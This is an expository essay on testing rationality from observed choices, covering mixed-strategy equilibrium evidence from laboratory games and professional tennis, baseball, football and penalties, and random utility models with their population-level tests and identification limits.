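Frequencies alone cannot define rational play. Cleo, who repeats Tails, Tails, Heads, plays exactly 20 Heads in 60 rounds. Wanda, who follows her wheel, has only about an 11% chance of playing exactly 20, so Cleo matches the equilibrium frequencies better than someone who really randomises. If Column plays his equilibrium strategy, each of Cleo's acts also earns her the same on average. But if Column noticed her pattern, she would lose 60 over the 60 rounds, while the equilibrium mixture would have won her 20 on average.

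Cleo's pattern produces 40 runs, more than three standard deviations above the expected number, so counting runs exposes her. But she could avoid detection without randomising, for example by working through the decimals of pi, playing Heads for 1, 2 or 3 and Tails for 4 to 9, and skipping the zeros. Her play would pass the usual tests even though every act was fixed in advance.

Cleo can do this for any finite test. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of random players must pass the other 95%, so many sequences pass it. She could write one down beforehand and follow it. Unless Column found the list, he could predict her no better than he can predict Wanda. Even if unpredictability is all that matters, an observer can't judge it from the sequence alone, because it depends on what the opponent knows and can work out.

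The tests also miss mistakes. If Row randomises but plays Heads 40% of the time, her total will still fall between 13 and 27 in about 82% of 60-round records. Yet a Column player who noticed this could cut her expected payoff from 1/3 to 1/5 by always playing Tails.

### Laboratory games

Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment is the best-known laboratory test. Twenty-five pairs of people took part, and each pair played 105 rounds of a card game. In each round, both players chose an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker. The first player won if both chose Jokers or if they chose different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. The winner received five cents. Because a round could end in only two ways, attitudes to risk made no difference to how people should play.

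In equilibrium, both players choose the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. The lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* report that the first players chose the Joker 36.2% of the time on average and the second players 42.6%. Both averages are quite close to the equilibrium rate of 40%.

The averages in O'Neill's data hide large differences between players. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) reanalysed the data one player at a time. Individual shares of Jokers ranged from 16% to 72%, whereas someone playing the equilibrium strategy for 105 rounds would usually fall between about 31% and 49%.

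In one pair, the second player chose the Joker in 72% of the rounds. The first player chose it in just a third, which was close enough to 40% to pass the first test. He won 83% of the rounds in which he chose the Joker and only 21% of the others, or 42% overall. He could have won 72% by always choosing the Joker, provided that his opponent didn't react.

Walker and Wooders tested whether each of the 50 players won equally often with Jokers and with number cards. At the 5% level, chance alone should produce two or three rejections, and they found ten. In a joint test of all 50 players, they rejected equal winning rates with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is the probability of getting data at least this far from the prediction if the prediction is correct. They also rejected independence for 15 players, 13 of whom switched too often.

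In 1990, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal criticised O'Neill's reliance on averages. They tested whether a player's next choice depended on either player's earlier choices, or on combinations of them. According to the lecture slides, they found some dependence for 62% of players. For 48%, the player's own previous two choices helped to predict the next one.

The opponents seem to have made little use of this. Brown and Rosenthal also checked whether players' choices were related to their opponents' choices in the same round, as they would be if players could predict them. They found such a relation for only 8%, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. This gives some support to Aumann's view that a mixed equilibrium describes what players believe about each other, since a player's choices can have a pattern and still be unpredictable to her opponent.

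Psychologists have long known that people switch too often when they try to produce random sequences. Rapoport and Budescu compared this task with playing a game. They could reject independence between successive choices for 80% of people who wrote down 150 imaginary coin tosses, 65% when people wrote out 150 moves of Matching Pennies in advance, and 40% when they played the game round by round. Having an opponent apparently makes people more random, though it may also make them remember their earlier choices less well.

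In some experiments, a computer does the randomising. Players divide 100 choices between their acts, and the computer shuffles the choices and plays one. The mixtures people choose still differ from equilibrium by small but statistically significant amounts, and about 10% of people put all their choices on a single act. Poor randomising therefore only partly explains why laboratory play departs from equilibrium.

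### Noise and learning

People may also fail to choose the best act because they make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better acts more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Their beliefs about each other's frequencies are nevertheless correct. In the most common version, a player chooses Heads with probability

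1/(1 + e^(−λ*D*)),

where *D* is the expected payoff of Heads minus that of Tails, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. When λ is 0, she chooses each act half the time. As λ grows, her mistakes become rarer and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the Heads and Tails game, *D* is 6*q* − 2 for Row and 2 − 6*p* for Column. Solving the two equations together gives these frequencies:

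| Sensitivity to payoffs (λ) | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 31% |
| 5 | 36% | 31% |
| 20 | 34% | 33% |

A Row player who makes mistakes plays Heads too often, and Column responds by playing Heads slightly too rarely. Large private bonuses in Harsanyi's model had a similar effect.

With a single value of λ, quantal response predicts that first players in O'Neill's experiment will choose the Joker 36.0% of the time and second players 42.7%, almost exactly the averages observed. Nash equilibrium predicts 40% for both, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But it has no adjustable number like λ, so the comparison slightly favors quantal response.

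Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that some quantal response equilibrium can fit any frequencies of play unless economists restrict the distribution of errors enough. The usual formula is more restrictive, but like Nash equilibrium it describes players who choose independently in each round, so it doesn't explain the dependence between rounds that Brown and Rosenthal found.

In learning models, past play can affect current choices. *Predicting How People Play Games* (Sarin and Vahid, 1999) used data from 12 games with a single mixed equilibrium, including O'Neill's, each of which people had played at least 100 times. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had shown that a simple reinforcement model predicted play in these games better than equilibrium did. In that model, the chance of choosing an act rises with the payoffs it has brought so far.

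In Sarin and Vahid's model, a player estimates each act's payoff and always chooses the act with the highest estimate, without deliberately randomising. She then moves that estimate part of the way towards the payoff she received. Suppose Row expects 0.5 from Heads and 0.3 from Tails, and corrects her estimate by a tenth of the error each time. She plays Heads, Column plays Tails, and she loses 1, so her estimate for Heads falls to 0.35. After a second such loss it falls to about 0.22, and she switches to Tails in the next round.

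This model fitted the data at least as well as Erev and Roth's, in which people choose at random. The comparison used averages over groups of players and blocks of rounds, so it doesn't show that either model describes how any particular person chose. Still, players who follow a fixed rule can produce frequencies like these, so the frequencies are weak evidence of randomising.

### Equal earnings in professional sport

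People who play a new game for five cents a round have little time or reason to master it. Walker and Wooders therefore studied professional tennis players, who have practised for years and play for large prizes.

They treated each point as a small zero-sum game. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which way the serve will go. In their hypothetical example, these are the server's chances of winning the point:

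| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points with either serve.

In real matches, nobody knows the four probabilities or sees the receiver's guesses, so an observer can't work out how often the server should aim left, which rules out the frequency test. But an observer can still check whether a server wins equally often in both directions, and whether the direction of each serve is independent of the directions of earlier ones.

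Walker and Wooders collected about 3,000 first serves from ten long matches, nearly all of them finals. They analysed each player's serves in each match separately by side of the court, which gave them 40 records averaging about 75 serves each. They rejected equal winning rates at the 5% level in only one record, when two rejections would be expected by chance. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.852, so the data were consistent with equilibrium.

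But the test had limited power. In their example, if all the receivers guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds, the joint test would detect this with probability 0.58. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, calculate that if receivers guessed left 60% of the time, the probability would be only 0.085, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. In 29 of the 40 records, the server's winning rates in the two directions differed by at least five percentage points, but there were too few serves to distinguish most of these differences from luck.

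Gauriot and colleagues used a far larger dataset of 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system between 2005 and 2009. They also kept each server's records separate within a match. Many of these records were short, so Walker and Wooders's test would have rejected equal winning rates in a sample like this even if the rates were exactly equal. The new test avoids this problem by adding a random draw to each record's result. Because the outcome then depends partly on chance, they ran the test 10,000 times on the same data.

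For men's first serves, the test rejected equal winning rates in only one of the 10,000 runs. In simulations based on Walker and Wooders's example, the test had a 0.85 probability of detecting receivers who guessed left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. Against such receivers, the server's winning rates would differ only slightly, at 65.4% on the left and 64.6% on the right, so the result is strong evidence that men come very close to equalising their winning rates.

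For women's first serves, the test rejected equality in 45% of runs. Gauriot and colleagues then divided the women's records by the receiver's ranking, because the receiver's guesses make the server's winning rates equal. They found no sign of a departure from equality for receivers ranked 17th or better, but clear departures for the rest. They suggest that men have less room for error because their serves are faster, so a man who guesses badly may never reach the top tournaments. An alternative test without the random draw did not find a departure for the lower-ranked women, but it was much less powerful.

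Players lost little by these departures. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a woman who fully exploited a typical opponent's mistakes could raise her chance of winning an even three-set match from 50% to about 51.4%.

Larger samples from American sports give less support to minimax play, meaning equilibrium play in a zero-sum game. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied over three million baseball pitches and 127,885 plays from the National Football League. They argue that earlier field studies often found no departures from minimax because their samples were too small.

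In baseball, Kovash and Levitt compared fastballs with other pitches on a scale that gives the batter 0 for an out, 1 for a walk, 2 for a single and up to 5 for a home run. Batters averaged 0.753 when the last pitch they faced was a fastball and 0.620 when it was not. Part of the gap arises because pitchers throw more fastballs when the count of balls and strikes favours the batter. But a gap remained when they compared pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter at the same count, which suggests that pitchers throw too many fastballs.

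In football, passing produced about 0.07 more expected points per play than running, so teams seem to run too often. Running may still make sense for a team that is ahead and wants to use up time, since the goal is to win, not simply to score. But the advantage of passing was larger in the first half, when using up time should matter less.

These estimates are averages over many players and teams, so they don't show which ones made mistakes. The evidence on skill is mixed. Good pitchers had the smallest gap between fastballs and other pitches, but the football teams with the best attacks had the largest gap between passing and running.

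### Pooling different opponents and situations

An observer often needs to combine records to have enough data, which can create differences that are not there. Suppose a footballer takes 50 penalties against each of two goalkeepers. The first is weaker on one side, so the kicker uses different mixtures against them:

| | Kicks to the left | Goals | Kicks to the right | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
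| **First goalkeeper** | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| **Second goalkeeper** | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| **Both** | 50 | 42 (84%) | 50 | 33 (66%) |

The kicker scores equally often on both sides against each goalkeeper, as the theory requires. An observer who treats the goalkeepers as identical would wrongly conclude that the kicker should kick to the left more often.

This is a serious problem for research on penalties, because the same two players rarely face each other many times. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, taken by more than 100 players. They mainly tested predictions that should hold even when different players' kicks are pooled, such as that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and these held. Among the 27 players with at least five kicks, the test rejected equal scoring rates at the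 10% level for five, when chance should produce about three rejections. Five kicks provide very little evidence about any one player.

Palacios-Huerta (2003) used data on 1,417 penalties and focused on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 each. He rejected equal scoring rates across kick directions at the 5% level for only two of the kickers. Gauriot and colleagues point out that he combined each kicker's penalties against different goalkeepers. He also combined kicks to the centre with kicks to the player's natural side.

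Even these records were fairly short. A player who scored 90% of the time on one side and 70% on the other, with 20 kicks to each, would fail a standard test only about a third of the time. The results are consistent with equilibrium, but also with some kickers making fairly large mistakes.

An experiment can avoid pooling opponents. *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025) describes an experiment in which junior footballers took repeated penalties against the same goalkeepers, with results consistent with equilibrium. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, an earlier account of this work, reports that treating different opponents as identical leads to false rejections of equilibrium. It recommends testing each pair separately and then combining the results, much as Walker and Wooders did for tennis.

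Pooling can also conceal differences. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best servers in men's tennis, separating high-pressure points, such as break points, from the rest. It also counts serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction. For the ten players together, the tests reject with 99% confidence the joint hypothesis that winning rates are equal and that pressure does not change how often each serve is used. Pooling the same data across pressure levels eliminates most of the rejections for individual players.

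Most of these servers used their more successful serves more often under pressure. John Isner, for example, usually served down the middle from the left side of the court, but served wide more often on important points. *Minimax Under Pressure* allows that this may be a good strategy. If a serve becomes less surprising each time the receiver sees it, a server might sensibly save the best one for important points. The match would then be one long game rather than a short game repeated at each point, so the usual tests would not apply.

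The study also has a pooling problem, because it combines matches against different opponents. It limits the problem by choosing receivers with similar rankings and playing styles. But servers face more pressure points against better receivers. If they also serve differently to better receivers, their choices will appear to change under pressure even if pressure has no effect.

### Professionals in the laboratory

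If professionals have learned a general skill of mixing, they should also mix well in unfamiliar games. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professional footballers played according to equilibrium in two laboratory games, O'Neill's game and one in which each player had two acts.

Levitt, List and Reiley, however, could not reproduce the result with professional footballers or world-class poker players. Wooders reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data in 2010 and argued that the data were inconsistent with equilibrium.

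The failed replications suggest that whatever professionals learn is tied to their sport. This would not make their play on the field less rational. A goalkeeper may react well to a kicker's habits without being able to solve an abstract card game. But an observer would probably be wrong to infer from the goalkeeper's record a general ability to find equilibrium strategies.

### Dependence between successive acts

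Professionals' play departs more from independence than from equal earnings. Walker and Wooders rejected independence for their 40 tennis records taken together, because the servers switched direction too often. Gauriot and colleagues found the same in a much larger sample. They estimate that a man who serves left and right equally often overall will follow a serve to the right with another to the right only 42% of the time, and a woman 34%. Higher-ranked men came closer to independence than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no difference among women.

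This tendency is clear in the sample as a whole but hard to see in one player's record. Only 7% of the men's records had significantly too many runs, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. A single server's record from one match would usually give an observer no good evidence that he was predictable.

Kovash and Levitt found excessive switching in baseball and football too. A pitcher was about four percentage points less likely to throw a fastball if his last pitch was a fastball, even compared with occasions when he had thrown the same number of each type of pitch in a different order. Football teams were ten percentage points less likely to pass after a pass. Their tendency to switch was 14.5 points after an unsuccessful play and 2.5 points after a successful one.

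This looks more like learning from recent results than tossing a coin. Kovash and Levitt estimate that a defence that exploited the pattern could give up about one point fewer a game, worth roughly half a win a season. They assume that a defence could halve the yards it gave up if it knew which type of play was coming. In tennis, *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon* similarly argues that serves may depend on earlier serves, on how well those worked, or on how long the game has lasted, even though its data passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests.

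But dependent choices can be consistent with equilibrium play. The independence test assumes that every round is the same game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) describe effects they call muscle memory: a serve may go better when the server has just practised it, or worse when the receiver has just seen it. If the last serve changes the chances of winning with the next one, the equilibrium mixture changes too, so rational players can produce dependent serves.

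Anderson and colleagues allowed for this by modelling the whole service game, in which a player serves until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. Their model includes three serve directions, the score and the directions of the previous two first serves. They analysed each pairing of server and receiver on a given surface separately, with about ten times as many serves per pairing as Walker and Wooders had. In equilibrium, all three directions must give the server the same chance of winning the service game as each other at any given stage.

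Most of the elite servers they studied failed this test, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. Small advantages on each point add up over a service game. A server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% wins about 62% of his service games instead of 50%. They estimate that Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic and could have won 91.5% by choosing the best serve direction at every stage.

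That figure assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the strategy behind it, because it is a pure strategy that receivers would eventually learn. They also calculate less predictable strategies that still improve on what the servers did. Their result is hard to reconcile with Gauriot and colleagues' finding for men. But Gauriot and colleagues sorted serves into only two directions and compared them without taking into account the score or the previous serve. Servers could equalise their winning rates on average and still miss opportunities at particular stages of a game.

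Anderson and colleagues also tried to explain the servers' mistakes. In most cases, the servers acted as if they were trying to win the current point, without planning for the rest of the game. This barely lowered their chances of winning. Their mistaken beliefs about which serves were likely to succeed did more harm. Given those beliefs, their choices were nearly optimal.

If this explanation is right, many of these servers were close to rational in Aumann's sense, because they responded well to their beliefs. But Anderson and colleagues had to estimate those beliefs from the serves, using models that assume servers choose well given their beliefs, apart from random influences on each choice. Hausman's problem therefore remains even with thousands of serves, because the same record could come from a server who reasons well from mistaken beliefs or from one who has accurate beliefs but does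 not act on them.

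## What population statistics can show about individual rationality

Even if an observer can learn little about a person from one act, the observer can collect one act from each of many people. Many surveys and market records take this form. The observer then knows what share of people chose each option, but not what any of them would have chosen on another occasion.

Suppose 60 people each play Row once in the Heads and Tails game, and 20 of them play Heads, which is the share the modeller's mixture implies. All 60 might be like Wanda, who plays Heads with probability 1/3. Or 20 might be like Hetty, who always plays Heads, while the other 40 always play Tails. On Osborne's population reading of mixed strategies, the second population is as much in equilibrium as the first.

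If Column can't tell the Row players apart, nobody's payoff depends on whether each Row player randomises or always plays the same side. Column meets Heads one time in three either way, and if he plays his equilibrium strategy, every Row player expects 1/3. If he can recognise individuals, he plays Tails against those who always play Heads, and Heads against those who always play Tails. All 60 then lose 1 in every round, while 60 people who randomised would still win 1/3 each on average.

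Column doesn't have to recognise people reliably. If he recognises a player with a fixed act with probability *r*, and otherwise plays his equilibrium strategy, she expects

(1 − *r*)/3 − *r* = (1 − 4*r*)/3.

This is below 1/3 for any *r* above zero, and negative once *r* exceeds 1/4.

A second round would reveal the difference to the observer too. People with fixed acts would all repeat them. If all 60 people randomised instead, each would change her act with probability 4/9, so about 27 would switch. The observer would have to track each person across both rounds, because two separate counts of 20 Heads would not distinguish the cases any better than one.

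### The random utility model

Economists usually analyse choice shares with the random utility model, which Block and Marschak developed around 1960. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) describes an agent who has a probability distribution over rankings of the options. For each choice, she draws a ranking and takes the highest-ranked available option.

The distribution of preferences can be interpreted in two ways, much like a mixed strategy. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, calls these the individual interpretation, in which one person's preferences vary, and the population interpretation, in which different people have different preferences. The model predicts the same choice shares under both.

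It does rule some shares out. Suppose half the customers of a canteen choose steak and half choose salmon. The canteen adds snails to the menu, and 60% now choose steak. No distribution of rankings can produce this, because anyone who ranks steak above both other dishes also ranks it above salmon, so at most 50% could choose it from the longer menu. (Customers who took the snails as a sign of a good kitchen, like Luce and Raiffa's diner, might well behave this way.)

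Block and Marschak generalised this reasoning. In the canteen, the share of customers who rank snails first, steak second and salmon last must equal the share who choose steak from the short menu minus the share who choose it from the long one. Here that is 50% − 60%, or −10%, which is impossible. Similarly, the share who rank steak last must be

1 − (share choosing steak over salmon) − (share choosing steak over snails) + (share choosing steak from all three).

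For any option *x* and any menu, the general formula takes the share of people who choose *x* from that menu, subtracts the shares who choose *x* from each menu that adds one option, adds the shares for each menu that adds two, and so on. The result is the share of people who rank *x* above everything else on the original menu but below everything missing from it. The Block and Marschak conditions require every such result to be zero or more. As Turansick recounts, Falmagne proved in 1978 that shares meeting these conditions always fit some distribution of rankings.

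Falmagne's result requires choice shares from every possible menu. McFadden and Richter found a condition that also works when some menus are missing, as *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out. The condition applies to any list of choices, such as "A from A and B", with repetitions allowed. The shares of people who make each choice on the list must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ranking.

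Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves in one paragraph that this condition is necessary and sufficient. He writes each ranking as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every choice a person with that ranking would make. A population's shares are then a weighted average of these rows. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so any population of consistent people meets the condition.

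For the converse, all the possible averages form a solid with flat faces, with the rankings at its corners. If the observed shares lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, so some set of weights on the choices gives the observed shares a higher total than any ranking. Stoye turns these weights into whole numbers. He first moves them slightly to make them fractions, then multiplies by a common denominator, and finally adds the same amount to every weight to remove any negative ones. Because the shares from each menu add up to 1, this last step raises every total equally, and the observed shares still have the higher total. Each weight can now serve as the number of times a choice appears on a list, and that list violates McFadden and Richter's condition.

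Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, shows that an observer can use linear programming to search for a distribution of rankings that fits the shares, instead of going through the infinitely many possible lists.

### Majorities round a cycle

Three equal groups of people rank three options differently:

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranks A, B, C** | A | B | A |
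| **Ranks B, C, A** | B | B | C |
| **Ranks C, A, B** | A | C | C |
| **Majority choice** | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

In Condorcet's paradox, known since 1785, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent. An observer who treated the population as one person would call that person irrational.

Now suppose each of the three majorities is 70%. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority choices, because agreeing with all three would create a cycle. In a mix of consistent rankings, the three shares can therefore add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so no such mix fits. Border proves that if all three shares are equal, some mix fits exactly when they lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

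The excess also puts a lower limit on how many people were inconsistent. If everyone answered all three questions, someone with consistent answers agreed with the majority at most twice, while someone whose answers followed the cycle agreed three times. An average of 2.1 therefore requires that at least 10% of people followed the cycle, though the observer can't tell which ones.

Shares that pass the test do not show that individuals are consistent. Majorities of two-thirds could come from the three consistent groups, but also from people who answer each question independently, choosing the majority option with probability 2/3. A third of those people would give answers that form a cycle in one direction or the other. The same majorities could even come from a population in which everyone is inconsistent, if two-thirds chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the remaining third chose the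 reverse.

A population can also fail the test for a mix of consistent rankings when its majorities form no cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example in which 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. The majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, but the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.2, and no mix of consistent rankings can exceed 2. People who all rank the options A, B, C could still produce these shares if they made mistakes and found A and C especially hard to compare, so failing the test doesn't show that anyone's preferences form a cycle.

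### Tversky's gambles

The same arithmetic applies to one person who answers the same questions many times, and it has changed how some researchers interpret the best-known evidence of cyclic preferences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step along this range, a slightly smaller prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. Someone who picks the larger prize when the chances look similar, but the better chance when they are far apart, will choose in a cycle.

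Tversky tested 18 students in a preliminary session and selected eight who showed signs of this. He then presented each pair to them 20 times and looked for cycles in the options that each student chose more than half the time. But a student whose ranking varied from one occasion to the next could produce such a cycle without ever having a cyclic preference, as the three groups do.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this objection in 2011. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, testing for a mix of consistent rankings instead of a consistent set of majorities. They concluded that many of the data sets were compatible with transitive preferences.

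With 20 repetitions of each pair, though, the test can miss violations. Suppose a student goes with the cycle in 14 of 20 answers on each of three pairs, or 42 times out of 60. A mix of consistent rankings allows at most 40 on average. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.7, so 42 is well within the range of chance. The student would need about 46 to fail the test at the usual 5% level.

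That same year, Michael Birnbaum objected that the new test uses only the shares and ignores which answers occurred together. A student who followed one cycle on some days and the opposite cycle on others could pass it, like the wholly inconsistent population above. Birnbaum preferred to compare complete sets of answers from each round of questions, allowing for errors. Regenwetter and his colleagues published a reply defending their approach. The mixture reading seems enough to undermine the claim that Tversky's majorities prove cyclic preferences, but Birnbaum is right that a good fit doesn't prove that preferences are consistent.

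*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the mixture reading to large language models. If a decision-maker's choices between moral principles fail the test, no mixture of consistent rankings of those principles can represent its judgements.

### Different populations with identical shares

Suppose the observer knows that everyone is consistent. The shares may still not show what rankings people have. Turansick describes an example by Peter Fishburn with four options, here apples, bananas, cherries and dates:

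| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| **First population** | apples, bananas, cherries, dates | bananas, apples, dates, cherries |
| **Second population** | apples, bananas, dates, cherries | bananas, apples, cherries, dates |

The populations have no ranking in common, but they produce the same shares from every menu. If apples and bananas are both available, half of each population chooses apples and half chooses bananas. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If neither is, half choose cherries and half choose dates.

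Apple lovers prefer cherries to dates in the first population and dates to cherries in the second. To tell the two populations apart, an observer has to ask the same person about both pairs. In general, as Turansick explains, shares can show how many people prefer *w* to *x* and how many prefer *y* to *z*, but not always how many have both preferences.

Two different distributions of rankings can't give the same shares when there are three or fewer options, provided that the observer has shares from every menu. With four or more options, it is common. Turansick proves that a distribution is not unique if and only if it includes two rankings that have the same options in some top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. Exchanging the lower parts of the two rankings, as between Fishburn's two populations, changes the distribution without changing the shares. Caradonna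 and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that whenever two distributions give the same shares, a finite series of exchanges of this general kind turns one into the other.

An economist can avoid the problem by assuming that some rankings don't occur, but this is a strong assumption when there are many options. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the fraction of possible rankings that such a model can include falls rapidly to zero as the number of options grows. Milder assumptions may not be enough. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) find that data on different people facing different budgets only partly determine the distribution, even if everyone prefers more of each product characteristic.

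Choices between gambles are more informative. In 2006 Gul and Pesendorfer proved that if everyone maximises expected utility, the shares of people choosing each option determine the distribution of utility functions uniquely. The reason is easy to see with three prizes, say $2, $10 and $30. We can set the utility of $2 to 0 and the utility of $30 to 1, and let *u* be a person's utility for $10. She takes a certain $10 over a gamble that pays $30 with probability *t* and $2 otherwise if *u* is greater than *t*. So if 70% take the $10 when *t* is 0.3 and 45% take it when *t* is 0.5, *u* lies between 0.3 and 0.5 for 25% of people. An observer can find the whole distribution of *u* by varying *t*.

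Lin extends the result to people who are averse to disappointment, meaning they give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble as a whole. The result doesn't hold for every alternative to expected utility. For one fairly simple theory, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

Even a unique distribution is consistent with both readings. The 25% might mean that a quarter of the people have a *u* in that range, or that everyone has one a quarter of the time.

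### Orderly totals from random behaviour

Inconsistent behaviour by individuals may not show up in aggregate demand. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) credits Gary Becker with being the first to recognise, in 1962, that erratic consumers can together produce well-behaved demand. Becker concluded that economic theory is "much more compatible with irrational behavior than had been previously suspected".

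Suppose many shoppers each have $10 for apples and pears, and each picks a point at random on the budget line. On average, they spend $5 on apples, so they buy an average of five apples each when apples cost $1 and two and a half when apples cost $2. Average demand falls as the price rises because higher prices shrink the range of bundles they can afford. This average demand is exactly that of a consistent shopper who always spends half her money on each fruit.

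The full distribution of purchases looks just as orderly. In a second population, each shopper could always spend a fixed fraction of her money on apples. One spends 10%, another 45%, and so on, with all fractions equally common. Each shopper maximises a utility function and satisfies GARP, but at any prices, their purchases are spread evenly along the budget line, just like the random shoppers' purchases.

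These random shoppers are Bronars's simulated choosers, and nearly all of them fail GARP when they face 25 budgets. So an observer who follows individuals can easily detect behaviour that is undetectable in the totals.

With two budgets, the totals are consistent with a wide range of violation rates. In the earlier example with apples and pears, a third of random shoppers meet each of the two conditions for violating GARP, and a ninth meet both. If the observer knows only the share who meet each condition, anything from none to a third of the shoppers may have violated GARP. Caliari and Petri discuss a similar case in which both shares are a half, so anything from none to half of the population may be inconsistent.

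Markets can also produce orderly results from random traders. In 1993 Gode and Sunder simulated markets in which computer programs made random bids and offers. When a rule prevented the programs from trading at a loss, they achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, much as human traders did. Without the rule, they did considerably worse.

The rule is powerful because the total gain from a trade doesn't depend on its price. If a buyer values something at $10 and it costs the seller $4, their combined gain is $6 at any price in between, and the price only determines how they divide it. High total gains are therefore weak evidence that traders are good at pursuing profit, because the market may produce those gains just by preventing the worst trades.

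### Separating people from moods

Recent studies try to measure how much of the variation in choices comes from differences between people. Si starts from a common assumption in this research, that each option has a place on a single scale of utility and that people choose more consistently between options that are further apart. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, they should choose A over C even more often.

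She tests this with an earlier experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. When all 31 people's choices were treated as one person's, 42% of all sets of three snacks violated the assumption, as did 99% of sets of five.

Some researchers would infer that people find certain snacks hard to compare. Si shows that differences in taste are enough to explain the pattern. These four groups produce all three percentages without anyone making a mistake:

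| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The data contain an example of Condorcet's paradox. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of choices, which is within Border's limit of two-thirds. The choices within every set of three, four or five snacks are consistent with a population in which people differ but each has a single scale of utility.

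The good fit is only moderately informative for small sets. Si calculates that such a population would fit two-thirds of randomly generated shares when there are three options, a quarter when there are four, and about 5% when there are five. Still, the assumption that people have the same preferences but find some comparisons difficult fits more of the random data and less of the real data.

Better evidence comes from a separate task, in which the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Twenty-six of them gave the same answer all ten times for Fruit Snacks and all ten times for M&M's. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Here most of the variation is clearly between people. That may not be true of other choices, since 90% of participants in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with lotteries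 changed at least one answer.

Si also examines 192,000 judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. About 30% of sets of three images violated the assumption when she treated the judgements as one person's, but only 0.1% did when she allowed people to differ. The public data don't identify the participants, so nobody can use them to check whether each person was consistent.

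Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, study people's choices over time. Their model lets each person's ranking of the options change in any way between periods, as long as the distribution of rankings doesn't depend on the menus people face. The model would fit any record of a single person's choices, but it can fail to fit records from many people, even if the choice shares within each period are consistent with it.

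For example, suppose everyone first chooses between A and B. In the second period, the experimenter randomly gives some people the same menu and others a menu with C added:

| Second menu | A, then A | A, then another | B, then A | B, then another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| **A, B and C** | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

When C is available, the share of people choosing A in the second period falls from 50% to 40%, which random utility allows. But the share choosing A in both periods rises from 10% to 30%, which is impossible under the model because anyone who would choose A from three options would also choose it from two with the same ranking. Separate surveys in each period would miss this increase because they don't link each person's two choices.

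Kashaev and colleagues applied their test to 2,135 people who made a series of choices between lotteries online. The choices of 8% were inconsistent with any fixed utility function, but the researchers couldn't reject their model for the population. They did reject a version in which everyone always maximises expected utility. The 8% may have changed their rankings or made mistakes, and the model's success doesn't show which.

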